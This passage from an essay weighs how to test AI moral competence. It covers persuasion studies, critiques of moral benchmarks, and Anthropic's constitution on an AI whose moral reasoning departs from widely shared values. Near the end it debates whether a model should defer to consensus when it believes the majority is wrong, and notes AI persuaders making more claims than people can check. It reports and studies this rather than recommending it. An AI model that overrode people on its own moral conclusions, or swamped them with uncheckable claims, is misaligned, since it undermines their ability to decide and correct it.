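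When the researchers asked people again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. So the widow would be wise to wait before acting on an argument that has just convinced her. But the effect of a good argument may fade too, and forgetting an argument doesn't show that it was wrong.

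### Testing moral competence

Researchers could avoid relying on ratings if they had a benchmark for moral judgment, meaning a set of questions with a way of scoring the answers. The usual approach is to compare a model's verdicts with people's. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that models' predictions were highly correlated with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations, but differed clearly from them in 52 cases. On a question where people are wrong, though, a better judge ought to differ from them. Riis's objection to ranking chess champions with Crafty applies here, since this kind of test rewards resemblance to whoever supplies the answers.

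*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an extreme example, MedEthEx, an early program that learned from one medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The program could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and at best it would predict what the ethicist who trained it would have advised.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. They say that existing attempts assume moral realism without arguing for it, and they object to using philosophers' dilemmas as test questions. For example, most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not save the five if the only way were to use one person as a means. A utilitarian would act in both cases. Philosophers use these cases to bring out where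 theories and intuitions conflict, so a benchmark that marks one answer correct takes a side in that conflict. LaCroix and Luccioni would rather ask which values a system follows and whose they are.

Their argument defeats any benchmark that claims to settle contested dilemmas. Asking whose values a system follows makes the choice of answers explicit, but it can't identify a system whose values are better than ours. Tests for contradictions are less vulnerable to the argument, because even a relativist can object when a system gives opposite answers to the same person in the same situation.

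Other researchers want to test how a model reaches its verdicts. A 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for appropriate reasons. According to UAB, the university of one of its authors, the paper explains why current tests can't prove competence and how to build tests that could. Haas and colleagues consider such proof essential before anyone relies on a model for decisions such as allocating organ transplants. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that they warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists two further difficulties from the *Nature* paper. Moral questions involve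 many interacting considerations, some irrelevant, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints instead of one.

*Discerning What Matters* describes one of the tests proposed in response to these worries. It asks models to pick out the morally relevant features of a scenario and say whether they need more information before reaching a verdict. This would catch a model that relies on surface cues. But the test scores answers against those of ethicists, so a model might lose points for noticing something the ethicists missed. The same problem arises with the models that listed more than twice as many considerations as people did, because we can't use a human answer key to tell whether the extra ones are padding or insights.

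*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tries to remove that limit by testing for structural conditions rather than agreement with a human standard. It also mentions an approach by Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert that judges a model by whether its justification survives critical scrutiny. Such tests allow for a model that is better than its examiners, but they are also easier for a coherent but badly mistaken model to pass. Justice Holmes's opinion on sterilization shows that people can give orderly reasons for a terrible decision.

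### When a model disagrees with nearly everyone

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that describes how Claude should behave and why. The constitution doesn't commit to a theory of what morality is. Anthropic wants Claude's ethics to stay close to values that major human traditions would recognize. If Claude comes to see further than people do on moral questions, Anthropic hopes it will help them see further too, through legitimate dialogue and argument. By default, Claude should still behave conventionally. If its reasoning leads to a serious conflict with values that most people share, Claude should take this as a strong sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems.

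The widow reasoned similarly when she estimated a 28% chance that her adviser was right. The rule protects people from a model that is confidently wrong, as KataGo was about its rings of stones. But it would also have required a model in 1738 that had concluded slavery was wrong to treat that conclusion as a likely error, since most people around it accepted slavery. The model could still have made Lay's argument to the worshippers, as long as it left the decision to them.

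Whether that is safe depends on what counts as legitimate argument. Anthropic's constitution treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. That test would catch hidden manipulation, but the AI systems in the persuasion experiments had little to hide. They made more claims than people had time to check. An AI system meant to help people see further would have to make fewer claims than it could and give people time to check them.
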